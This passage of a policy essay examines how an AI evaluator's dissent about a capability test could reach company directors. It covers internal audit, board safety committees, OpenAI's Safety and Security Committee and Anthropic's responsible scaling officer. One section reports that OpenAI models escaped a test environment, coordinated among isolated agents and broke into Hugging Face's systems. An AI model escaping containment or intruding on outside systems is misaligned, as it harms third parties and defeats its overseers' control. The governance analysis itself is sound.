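Schuett left open how a company would set up the function. Gomez and colleagues, most of them at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce in London, address that question and discuss four choices.

| Choice | Options | What it would mean for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | Models, the technical systems around them, or governance | A model audit asks whether the test was good enough, and a governance audit asks what happens to people who say it wasn't |
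| Who does the work | Employees, outside specialists, or both | Employees are easier to approach, while outsiders have less to fear from management |
| How often | Yearly, every three or six months, when something happens, or continuously | Only a review prompted by an event could respond to a single concern |
| What auditors may see | Organisation charts and minutes, written procedures, interviews and incident records, or the models and logs themselves | Interviews are where dissent is most likely to come out |

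Model audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they are expensive and go out of date fast as people find new ways to get more out of a model. Governance audits, which rely mostly on interviews and documents, are the cheapest. Their findings last longer because companies rarely change who has the authority to decide what. They cover how concerns are escalated, how release decisions are made and who can override safeguards, so they matter most to employees who dissent.

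A governance audit can also pass a company that is in serious trouble. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax. In 2017 it had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it still failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited. An AI company could likewise have an excellent written escalation procedure that nobody has dared to use.

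Two of the proposed checks bear directly on the evaluator's case. One is to read the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee to find out whether any release went ahead despite documented safety concerns or dissent. The other is to confirm that the people testing for dangerous capabilities used rigorous techniques to draw them out, which the evaluator doubts.

The check on minutes works only if someone recorded the dissent. At HBOS the minutes left out Moore's warning about sales growth, so an auditor who read them later would have seen no sign of concern. An auditor would do better to ask evaluators which releases they had objected to, then trace each objection upward to see how far it got. That takes interviews, which Gomez and colleagues class as medium-to-high in sensitivity because they can reveal how teams bend the rules under pressure. Gomez and colleagues also say that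 without this kind of evidence auditors can judge only how a control looks on paper.

The proposed tiered access creates a small problem for the evaluator. To keep secrets from leaking, generalist auditors would see policies, governance documents and personnel records, while technical specialists would see test results and the models themselves in a secure room with no outside network connection. The first auditor the evaluator approaches may therefore not have clearance to hear the details. But that auditor could check the personnel records of people who had raised concerns to see whether their ratings or pay had dropped afterwards.

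Reviewing the evaluator's complaint probably doesn't require the highest level of access, because the complaint is about method. The research organisation METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether bad actors could retrain one of its open models, gpt-oss-120b, to dangerous levels, and made recommendations without using the model. A specialist could likewise judge whether a handful of attempts per task with poor tools was enough.

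Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed staffing model, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists as needed. This lets the company keep its most sensitive material with employees while adding people whose careers don't depend on the company. Full outsourcing is quick to set up, and a company can move the work in-house later. The British bank Monzo outsourced the whole function at first and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

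Yearly audits of high-risk areas are the professional norm, but Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss two releases out of three. They recommend adding short reviews after specific events, such as a release without the required safety sign-off. A company could also start one when an evaluator formally dissents. A review of six to eight weeks would still take much longer than nine days, so it would help only with the next release unless the board was willing to delay this one.

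### What the studies measured

Internal audit has better evidence behind it than the three lines model as a whole. Schuett cites a 2020 study by Carcello and colleagues that compared audited and unaudited business units at 37 German multinationals. Perceived risk fell more in the audited units. Comparing units within the same company is a strength because they share a board and a culture. However, the study measured perceived risk, which an audit could lower without reducing the actual risk. Auditors also tend to examine the riskiest units first, and those units' ratings have the most room to fall.

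Ege's 2015 study of American companies linked higher-quality internal audit with less misconduct by managers, after allowing for the quality of the board and the outside auditor. This is encouraging, but the link could also arise because dishonest managers deny their auditors money and talent. Schuett also cites a 2008 study by Coram, Ferguson and Moroney, which used a fraud survey of 491 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Those with internal audit were more likely to detect and report theft of their assets. Organisations that outsourced all of their internal audit were less likely to do so than those that kept at least some of it in-house, which lends some support to the mixed staffing that Gomez and colleagues recommend.

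These studies are only indirect evidence about AI model evaluators. Theft and false accounts leave records, so everyone can eventually agree that they happened, but a mistaken judgment that a model is safe may leave no trace until someone misuses the model. The studies do make it plausible that competent auditors with access find things that managers would prefer to keep quiet.

### WorldCom, 2002

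Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit at WorldCom, then one of the largest telephone companies in the United States. Her team mostly checked whether operations ran efficiently, while an outside firm, Arthur Andersen, audited the accounts. For most purposes she reported to the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan. The Institute's current standards list almost exactly this reporting arrangement as an example of impaired independence.

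In March 2002, the head of the wireless business complained to Cooper that Sullivan wanted to raise the company's reported profit by using $400 million the division had set aside for bills customers would probably never pay. Andersen saw nothing wrong with the plan. Cooper took the matter to the audit committee, and Sullivan backed down, but he warned her to stay out of such things in future.

The amount to set aside for unpaid bills is an estimate, and people can disagree about it in good faith. The episode therefore resembles the evaluator's situation more than the fraud that made Cooper famous does. A manager lost an argument about a judgment and went to internal audit, and the audit committee heard about it in time to make a difference. However, he was a senior executive with far more standing than an evaluator on a research team.

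That spring her team began to examine the company's capital spending, working partly at night so that few people would notice. They found huge entries with no paperwork. WorldCom paid other telephone companies to use their lines, an ordinary running cost, but Sullivan's staff had recorded much of it as investment. That spread the cost over many years and turned losses into profits. When Sullivan learned of the audit, he asked Cooper to put it off until later in the year. She went to the chairman of the audit committee instead. About two weeks later the board dismissed Sullivan and the company announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in July.

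Cooper reached the directors despite having the wrong reporting line, probably because WorldCom was lucky in its auditor and not because reporting lines don't matter much. She had to hide an audit from the executive who supervised her, and the false entries had been accumulating for more than a year before she found them. Several accountants in Sullivan's department had made those entries with serious misgivings, and some had thought about resigning, but internal audit learned of the entries from the ledger rather than from them.

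It also helped that Cooper could prove the entries had no supporting documents. When the audit committee asked Sullivan to justify them, he couldn't do so convincingly, so the directors didn't need much expertise to decide. The evaluator can't offer an audit committee evidence that clear.

### Friction, capture and scarce skills

Schuett raises three objections to internal audit and thinks none of them outweighs the benefits.

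One objection to internal audit is that auditors slow things down and annoy people. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, which could have delayed the release by additional weeks or months. The reply is that such a delay would be good for society and perhaps for the company, because rushed releases are expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

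The part about society is right, but Bard is a weak example. Its mistakes embarrassed Google in front of investors, who punish such errors quickly. Investors can't be counted on to punish a release that makes cyberattacks slightly easier for strangers. Even if the evaluator is right about the model, the company may never suffer for the mistake, so the board can't treat safety delays as self-interest. A better reply to the complaint about friction is that auditors can't stop a release. They report to the board, and directors decide whether to delay after hearing both sides.

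Capture is the more serious objection. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Roussy, one of the researchers Schuett cites, interviewed internal auditors in Quebec's public sector for a 2013 article and found that they acted largely as helpers and protectors of the top manager, and much less as watchdogs for the audit committee. These were public bodies in one province, and Cooper is a counterexample. But the finding isn't surprising, because auditors work near the manager every day and the committee meets only a few times a year.

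Schuett responds by proposing outside checks, such as external auditors and independent teams that attack the model. These would help with the quality of tests but do less for the evaluator, who needs to talk to someone inside the company this week. A board would probably help the evaluator more by setting the chief audit executive's pay itself, a decision the standards leave to management.

The third objection is that very few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett recommends a mix of training auditors in AI and training AI governance specialists in audit. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors who come from the company's own technical teams may end up checking controls they recently helped to design, and so need a cooling-off period first. There is also no established method for auditing a frontier AI developer. Schuett expects one to be difficult to create, because AI safety has no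 settled best practices to compare a company with, and thinks it might soon be out of date because the risks and the research change so fast.

This shortage limits how well internal audit can judge whether a test was good. It has much less effect on checking whether a disagreement reached the people who should have heard of it, since that takes ordinary audit skills like interviewing people and following a paper trail. If a company can afford to build only part of the function at first, the part that checks how disagreements were passed on is easier to staff.

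### Stock exchange rules

The New York Stock Exchange already requires every listed company to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. A newly public company has one year to set up this function and can outsource it to a provider other than its independent auditor.

The exchange has proposed extending that period to five years (Dunshee, *IPOs*, 2026). It argues that new public companies are already busy upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff, and that other rules protect investors in the meantime. A company that released a major model every 110 days would release about sixteen in five years.

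The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, closed comments on September 8, 2026. CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline* reports that there were more than 100 letters and that the vast majority opposed the change or expressed concerns. Auditors have an interest in rules that require companies to employ them, and the Institute of Internal Auditors led the joint letter against the change. But the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents people whose money is at stake, also objected. One of the few supporters wrote that internal audit had become a "check the box exercise".

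The exchange also pointed out that its main competitor, Nasdaq, doesn't require internal audit at all. Nasdaq proposed such a rule in February 2013 but withdrew it after receiving comments, saying it intended to revise and resubmit it. Most of the letters came from chief financial officers complaining about the cost, according to Davis Polk's *Nasdaq's Internal Audit Proposal Criticized* (2013). The cost was real, particularly for small companies, but the officers may have had another reason to object, since internal auditors also audit finance departments.

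Nasdaq's lack of an internal audit requirement matters for AI companies. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are listed there, and Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed for an initial public offering and intended to list there too. Companies can set up internal audit voluntarily, but none of the frontier AI developers seemed to have done so when Schuett argued for it.

A listed AI company with an internal audit function might use it only to check its finances. It could satisfy its investors and the law without its auditors ever reviewing a capability test or questioning an evaluator. Even the New York Stock Exchange rule, which mentions risk management, lets the company decide which risks to audit. No exchange requires the board to include safety testing in the audit plan, so an evaluator at a listed company would need to find out whether the board had done so.

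## Board risk and safety committees

The chief risk officer and the chief audit executive both take concerns to a board committee, so how well either route works depends on the directors who hear those concerns. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that without a board to check them, senior managers can chase short-term results and ignore risks. At most listed companies, the audit committee does much of this checking. Financial firms often have a separate risk committee too.

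A separate risk and safety committee would give an audit committee chair somewhere to send an evaluator's argument about test settings if the chair thinks it belongs elsewhere. But the new committee's members would still be part-time directors who mostly know what executives tell them, so a lot depends on how the company sets it up.

### What a committee needs in order to hear bad news

Committee members should come from outside management. If the chief executive sits on the committee, the evaluator's note goes to the person who probably most wants the release, and the chief risk officer has to criticise the chief executive face to face.

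The committee also needs a budget that it can spend without asking an executive. Suppose an evaluator and a research lead disagree about a cyberattack test. Few directors could tell who is right, but with their own budget they could pay a specialist to spend two days reading the test logs and a few more days rerunning part of the test. Otherwise, they would have to rely on the research lead's own explanation.

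Directors should meet the heads of risk and internal audit on a fixed schedule, without other managers present. If these meetings happen only on request, asking for one looks like an accusation against the chief executive, and officers who want to keep their jobs will put off asking.

These measures help directors ask better questions, but they don't guarantee that anyone will mention the evaluator. For that, the company needs a rule on which staff concerns must reach the committee. Under one possible rule, if someone who worked on a test required by the safety framework objected in writing to its method or result, the directors would receive the objection in the employee's own words, with the research lead's reply attached, before they reviewed the release. This would cover dissent as well as rule-breaking, and nobody could soften the objection before it reached the directors.

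The directors could probably handle the number of objections they would receive. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a developer runs ten required tests for each release, receives a written objection to one test in three, and releases a major model every 110 days. The committee would then get about eleven objections a year. If staff started objecting to everything, the committee could have an adviser sort the objections, as long as the adviser worked for the directors.

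If the rule raised each person's chance of passing on a concern in the earlier example from 80% to 95%, a route through two people would work 90% of the time instead of 64%. People would follow the rule only if they expected someone to notice when they didn't, so internal audit would have to compare staff's written objections with the papers directors received.

### Schuett's committee and a mandatory one

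Schuett treats the risk committee mainly as the recipient of the chief risk officer's reports. The three lines article doesn't specify the committee's budget, its advisers or which staff concerns it must hear, so a company could follow the article closely and still leave the evaluator dependent on the chief risk officer's judgment.

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, propose that states amend corporate law to require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would be independent directors with expertise in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI labs and other companies. The committee would keep up with the risks, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and set up a structure for holding management to the framework.

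Proponents model board risk and safety committees on the audit, pay and nomination committees that listed companies already have. They accept that a new committee would cost startups money they would rather spend on building models, but think the stakes justify it. Expert members would also fix a weakness of ordinary boards, since they would understand why the number of attempts per task matters when testing an AI model.

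Finding three such experts who are also independent could be hard. Fan and Nguyen suggest keeping a public list of willing researchers on the website of the investors' trade association, and they describe the startup investment world as a tight-knit community. The people best able to judge a capability test may well be former colleagues of the research lead or hope to work for the company. The proposal is aimed at startups, so it may not cover Google or Meta.

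Fan and Nguyen also leave out a way for staff to reach the committee, even though they base their case for it partly on the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 believing that the company had repeatedly failed to address their concerns. They mention that audit committees must have a procedure for receiving complaints about accounting. A similar duty to receive complaints about safety tests would be a small addition to their proposal, and it would probably matter more to the evaluator than the rest of the proposal.

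### Ethics boards

An ethics board advises a company on ethical questions or reviews its decisions, usually without being part of the board of directors. Google DeepMind has an internal Responsibility and Safety Council that recommends whether projects should go ahead. Microsoft's Aether Committee has regularly invited engineers into its working groups. Schuett suggests that an ethics board could do some of the third line's work if it is independent of management but still part of the organisation.

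The evaluator might find an ethics board easier to approach than a director. Its members may already know how the tests work, and talking to one of them is a much smaller step than writing to the board of directors. If one member regularly attended the research team's reviews, they might hear about the disagreement without anyone having to report it.

An internal ethics board usually has little power, and management can dismiss its members or close it. An external board is harder to silence, but it knows less about the company, and sending it details of a dangerous capability is risky. Google shut down an external AI council in 2019, a week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

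The public at least learned from the Axon resignations that something was wrong, but such resignations would not help an evaluator with nine days left. An ethics board would help only if it could write directly to the directors' risk committee, and even then the evaluator would rely on its members in the same way as on the risk team.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board has had a committee devoted to AI safety since May 2024. The committee OpenAI (2024) first announced was led by four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and could only make recommendations to the full board.

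In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight committee without Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns.

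In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, and the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend all meetings of the company's board. The committee's other three members sat on both boards.

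The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's restructuring on conditions they negotiated with the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, one condition is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The committee can also require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release. On paper, a director who hears a concern from the evaluator legally should not weigh it against lost revenue.

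The committee has used its power. Kolter, its chair, testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had formally asked for model delays twice and had caused others by requesting more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. A chair has some interest in making the committee look effective, and the reasons for the delays aren't public. Still, the testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than an organisation chart, because it shows directors slowing down releases while they and the chief executive kept their jobs.

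Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works full-time for the committee, although the nonprofit has hired people to give away money. The for-profit company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, but the agreement covering this isn't public. Part-time directors with no staff of their own would struggle to investigate the evaluator's claim in nine days.

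The committee's expertise has improved, though. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit board and the committee. His background makes him very likely to understand an evaluator's complaint about a capability test. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and did not think the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

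### What the committee heard before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The warnings had started in May, when AI agents that the company meant to keep apart began exchanging messages. On June 27, staff handling the problem linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it was not required. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days later, after a patch.

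Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these events at the time. OpenAI says the committee was later given oversight of the investigation, but the attack had already happened by then. One employee said afterwards that related incidents had been going on for a while, so at least some staff knew more than the public, and possibly more than the directors.

The rule above would not have caught this, because nobody needed to object to a test result. The company would have needed a second trigger that automatically sends certain events to the committee, such as a model gaining access to a network it shouldn't reach. This is easy to propose with hindsight, and the staff involved may have thought the problem was minor. That possibility is a good reason to have a fixed trigger instead of asking busy engineers to decide during an incident whether directors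 would want to know.

### Can OpenAI's staff go to it directly?

OpenAI's published arrangements don't appear to give employees a right to raise a concern with the safety committee. Under the policy it published in October 2024, certain kinds of alleged misconduct went to the audit committee. The company handled concerns about business or policy decisions separately, and these would probably have included disagreements about whether a test was hard enough.

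OpenAI's current policy improves on the usual hotline by treating "AI Safety Concerns" as a separate category from misconduct. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, the policy's examples include gaps in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The evaluator's complaint would fit that description reasonably well.

Subject experts and senior leaders review these concerns, which then only "potentially" go to the Safety and Security Committee. Someone else therefore decides whether the directors hear from the evaluator, and that person may be one of the executives who want the model released. The company promises to acknowledge a concern within two business days and give an update within 30 days. If the release is nine days away, the evaluator could get an acknowledgement before the release but no update until three weeks after it.

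Some staff can reach directors anyway. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, who wrote to the committee and two other bodies the following week. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Balesni had worked on limits for hard-to-monitor models in discussion with board members and top executives. So at least one researcher could talk to the board, though about a project he believed senior people supported.

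The three wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation found they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company had not disclosed specific reasons. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and none of the three claims that OpenAI dismissed them for writing to directors. But they put their case to the committee only after losing their jobs, when the committee could do much less for them.

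An earlier dismissal is closer to the evaluator's situation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had shared a memo about the company's security with some directors. He says OpenAI told him that it fired him instead of giving him a warning because of the memo. In *OpenAI #8* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz takes this account as a sign of retaliation. OpenAI has denied that raising concerns with the board led to his departure. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee who knows the story would hesitate to email a director.

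OpenAI may be opening another route for concerns to reach its directors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organisations would begin assessing the company's models and safeguards on site, with protocols that cover discussions with employees. An assessor who can talk to evaluators might learn of a disputed test sooner than a director would. This would help most if assessors could report what they heard to the committee.

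### What Delaware law expects

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but Delaware directors have a legal duty of oversight, and shareholders can sue them for breaching it. The duty goes back to a 1996 case, *Caremark*.

For years, almost any oversight system was enough to satisfy this duty. *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the 2019 Blue Bell ice cream case, made it more demanding. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular time for discussing it. The court held that government inspections and managers' reports to the board about operations were no substitute for a board-level system. Ice cream was the company's only product, so food safety was critical to its business.

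In 2021, a Delaware court applied the same reasoning in a ruling against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The judge accepted for the purposes of the motion that no committee was specifically responsible for airplane safety, that the board did not discuss safety regularly, that management decided when to report on it, and that employees had no way to bring safety complaints to the directors. The court treated this last failing as one sign that the directors were failing in their duty.

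A frontier AI developer that sells little except AI models would struggle to argue that their safety is a side issue. But both cases involved heavily regulated products, and it would be harder to sue over a risk that no law covers. California has narrowed that gap with its AI safety law, SB 53, under which a company can face penalties for failing to follow its published framework.

This helps the evaluator only a little, because directors who set up a committee, met regularly and heard nothing about the disputed test would almost certainly not be liable.

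### Boeing's new safety committee

Boeing's board set up an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, after the second crash. The shareholders' suit ended in a $237.5 million settlement, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed in the settlement to add a director with safety experience and to create an ombudsperson to whom certain employees could bring concerns. These changes gave the company, at least formally, most of what the 2021 ruling had found missing.

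The second suit showed that the change at board level was real, but the situation further down the company was much worse. After the crashes, Congress required the Federal Aviation Administration to appoint a panel of outside experts to study Boeing's safety culture. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews. Its February 2024 report described a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety.

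Boeing employees were unsure which of several reporting systems to use and when. Some doubted that the systems would let them speak openly without retaliation. The company had reorganised the unit whose engineers check aircraft on the regulator's behalf, which made it harder for managers to interfere with them. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed.

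Four years after Boeing's committee started work, the directors were hearing far more about safety, but the people who knew most about it were still unsure how to report a problem or whether doing so was wise. The directors apparently received reports that had passed through management, on subjects management had chosen to track. The committee might still have made Boeing safer in ways the panel didn't measure, and an engineering company with well over 100,000 employees takes a long time to change.

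An AI company's board committee could easily meet every month and review a chart of capability scores, all below the threshold, without learning that an evaluator doubts whether one of the scores means anything. Directors could find out by talking to a few evaluators, without their managers present, before each major release.

### Bank risk committees

Risk committees have been a legal requirement for longer in banking than in any other industry. Rules that followed from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 now require American bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have one. An outside director must chair the committee, which must meet at least quarterly and keep full records, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. At banks with $100 billion or more, the chief risk officer reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive.

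European Union law requires significant banks to let the head of risk warn the non-executive directors directly, and it bars them from removing that person without the directors' approval. Paul Moore proposed something similar after HBOS dismissed him.

The table compares four committees on the points that matter to the evaluator.

| Committee | Outside directors | Its own help | How staff concerns arrive |
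|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett's risk committee | Not specified | Not specified | Through the chief risk officer |
| Fan and Nguyen's safety committee | All three members | In-house and outside experts | Not specified |
| OpenAI's committee | Yes, since September 2024 | No dedicated staff publicly known | Possibly, after review by experts and senior leaders |
| Risk committee at the largest American banks | The chair must be one | At least one member with risk experience | Through the chief risk officer, who must report emerging risks |

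None of the four gives an ordinary employee a right to be heard. The bank rules come closest because they require a named officer to report problems, but that officer decides what counts as a problem.

Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and Ye, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), found that setting up a board risk committee did not lower a bank's risk on average. In their theory, a good committee helps a bank take the amount of risk its directors want, which can be a lot. Many large banks had created committees before the law required them, presumably because the directors found them useful.

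Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), found that American banks that scored higher on an index of risk management before the financial crisis had less exposure to extreme losses and fewer bad loans during it. The index combines the experience and activity of the board's risk committee with the standing of the chief risk officer, so the study can't isolate the committee's effect. Well-run banks may also have been more likely both to score highly and to do well in the crisis.

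Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had a risk committee but no chief risk officer for much of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that management had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the directors had not held management to account. A committee that gets most of its information through one officer loses its main source when the post is empty.

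The finding that committees don't lower risk on average should worry an AI company's outside critics more than its evaluators. An evaluator wants directors to know about a disagreement over releasing a model before they decide. If directors hear both sides and release the model anyway, the committee has served the evaluator's purpose, even though the risk to everyone else is unchanged. Lowering that risk would require directors who want less of it, which depends on whom the company appoints and what duties they owe and to whom.

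### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

The actions of OpenAI's directors in November 2023 show what can happen when concerns do reach the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director himself, later testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about the conduct of Sam Altman, the chief executive. He sent it in a form that would disappear after they read it because he feared it would leak. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had also told staff that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading the company to artificial general intelligence, according to Karen Hao's reporting, recounted in Fortune (2025).

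On November 17 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with directors, which made it hard for them to do their job. Fan and Nguyen recount what followed. Within a day, investors and employees were pressing for his return. On November 20 Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, announced that it would hire him to lead a new lab. That same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. By November 22 Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. D'Angelo stayed and later joined the safety committee.

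The dispute involved more than a conflict between safety and profit. An outside review for the new board concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused Altman's dismissal and that his conduct did not require it. The old directors also handled the dismissal badly. They told almost nobody beforehand and gave a vague reason, so employees had little reason to set aside their loyalty to Altman. The crisis also threatened a planned share sale from which many employees stood to make money.

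Even so, the episode is a fair test of how useful a route to directors is. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they lost the dispute within five days because he could take the staff and the main partner with him. Most of them then lost their seats. Directors who remember this may be slower to confront a chief executive, so protecting the evaluator from retaliation is not quite enough if the directors can also be driven out.

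But dismissing the chief executive is the most extreme thing a board can do, and the evaluator is asking only for a test to be rerun with more attempts and better tools, which might delay a release by a week or two. Few employees would threaten to resign over that, and Microsoft would probably not respond by offering anyone a lab to run. Kolter's committee seems to have obtained its two delays without a conflict. A narrow power that directors use now and then is probably more useful to an evaluator than a sweeping one they can use only once.

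The narrow power still needs a means of enforcement in case the chief executive refuses to comply. At OpenAI, that is supposed to be a contractual right of approval over safety and security decisions, which would make defiance a breach of contract. OpenAI has not published the wording, so outsiders cannot tell how far the right extends, or whether "safety and security" would cover a disagreement about the number of attempts in a test.

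Employees could be the other source of strength. In 2023 they threatened to leave in support of the chief executive, and in their letter they rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast. By 2026, 394 of them had signed a petition on pacing AI development, according to Korbak and colleagues. If a chief executive overruled the committee on a release and the staff found out, they might side with the directors this time. But they can't do so if the committee settles every dispute in private.

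## An independent responsible scaling officer

At OpenAI, subject experts and senior leaders decide which employees' concerns reach the safety committee. A company could instead make one named person responsible for the safety framework and expect that person to tell the directors when something is wrong. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has included this role, called the responsible scaling officer, since its first version in 2023. The officer has authority over releases, but the policy would not stop the chief executive from replacing an officer who used it.

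### What Anthropic's officer does

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) makes the officer, "a designated member of staff", responsible for putting it into practice. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, monitors whether it has enough resources, and interprets it where the wording is unclear. Staff can report suspected violations to the officer.

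Much of the officer's work concerns Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess how dangerous its models are. Company experts draft each report, and colleagues comment on it, looking for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the officer read the report and the comments, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the releases or research that depend on it. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

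An evaluator could use this process to dissent, for example by commenting that a test allowed too few attempts. Anthropic asks commenters to point out weak methods. The comment would go to the directors even if the chief executive and the officer both thought it was wrong.

The comments would probably reach the directors late, though. The directors get them after the two executives have decided, and Risk Reports don't come out with each new model. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed before, but the steps for collecting comments and informing the directors apply only to Risk Reports. If an evaluator objected nine days before a release, the directors might not read the objection until three months after the release.

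The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the danger. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggest that Anthropic could go further and require the board's approval before it releases any model above a certain capability level. They consider this a fairly small burden, and it would give directors a reason to question the officer before the decision.

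The officer also has few fixed rules to enforce. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company still paused the general release of new advanced models that November. Under the current policy, starting or ending such a pause is mostly a matter of judgment.

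### The chief scientist as scaling officer

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over as its responsible scaling officer in October 2024. The previous officer, Sam McCandlish, is also a co-founder and was chief technology officer at the time. Anthropic was hiring a head of responsible scaling when Kaplan took over, so other people presumably do much of the daily work.

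A chief scientist has an advantage in the role because they understand the tests. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as best-of-N, in which testers give the model many attempts and count the best one. A chief scientist would see at once why that omission mattered. The evaluator in the invented case has almost the same complaint. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps.

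If the chief scientific officer is also the responsible scaling officer, the scaling officer is less useful as a separate route for concerns. In the invented case, the chief scientific officer is already the third of the four people between the evaluator and the board, so an evaluator who goes around the research lead to the scaling officer reaches someone in the same chain. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a hostile manager on both routes cut the chance of a concern reaching the directors from 64% to 18%.

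The EU's Code of Practice separates the two jobs, but Anthropic isn't necessarily in breach. According to Williams and Freund, the company has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, and it may have given the monitoring role to someone else.

A second conflict would remain even if the officer had no other job. The officer approves releases, interprets the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. An employee who reports that a release relied on an inadequate test may be reporting to the person who approved the release and who decides whether the test was adequate.

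### Complaints about the officer

In 2024, an Anthropic employee explained online how the reporting system worked. Staff could report anonymously through an outside company's platform, and reports went to the officer by default. Anyone who did not trust the officer could report to the board instead, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, a director and the company's president. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others in the discussion objected that someone worried about him would hardly want to write to her. The Anthropic employee thought she would give such a complaint a fair hearing, but offered to suggest adding another director.

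The current policy is somewhat better. Staff must have a choice of recipients for complaints, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to give the board quarterly updates on all complaints, whether or not it finds them justified. It must tell the board promptly if a justified complaint involves a material safety risk.

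However, the policy does not require that the director be independent of management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned stock market listing, shows that Daniela Amodei is still president and now also chairs the board, and that Dario Amodei is a director. Under its policy, Anthropic could therefore send a complaint about the officer to either of them, though it may well have chosen someone else. The policy also has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who makes the final decision on each Risk Report jointly with the officer.

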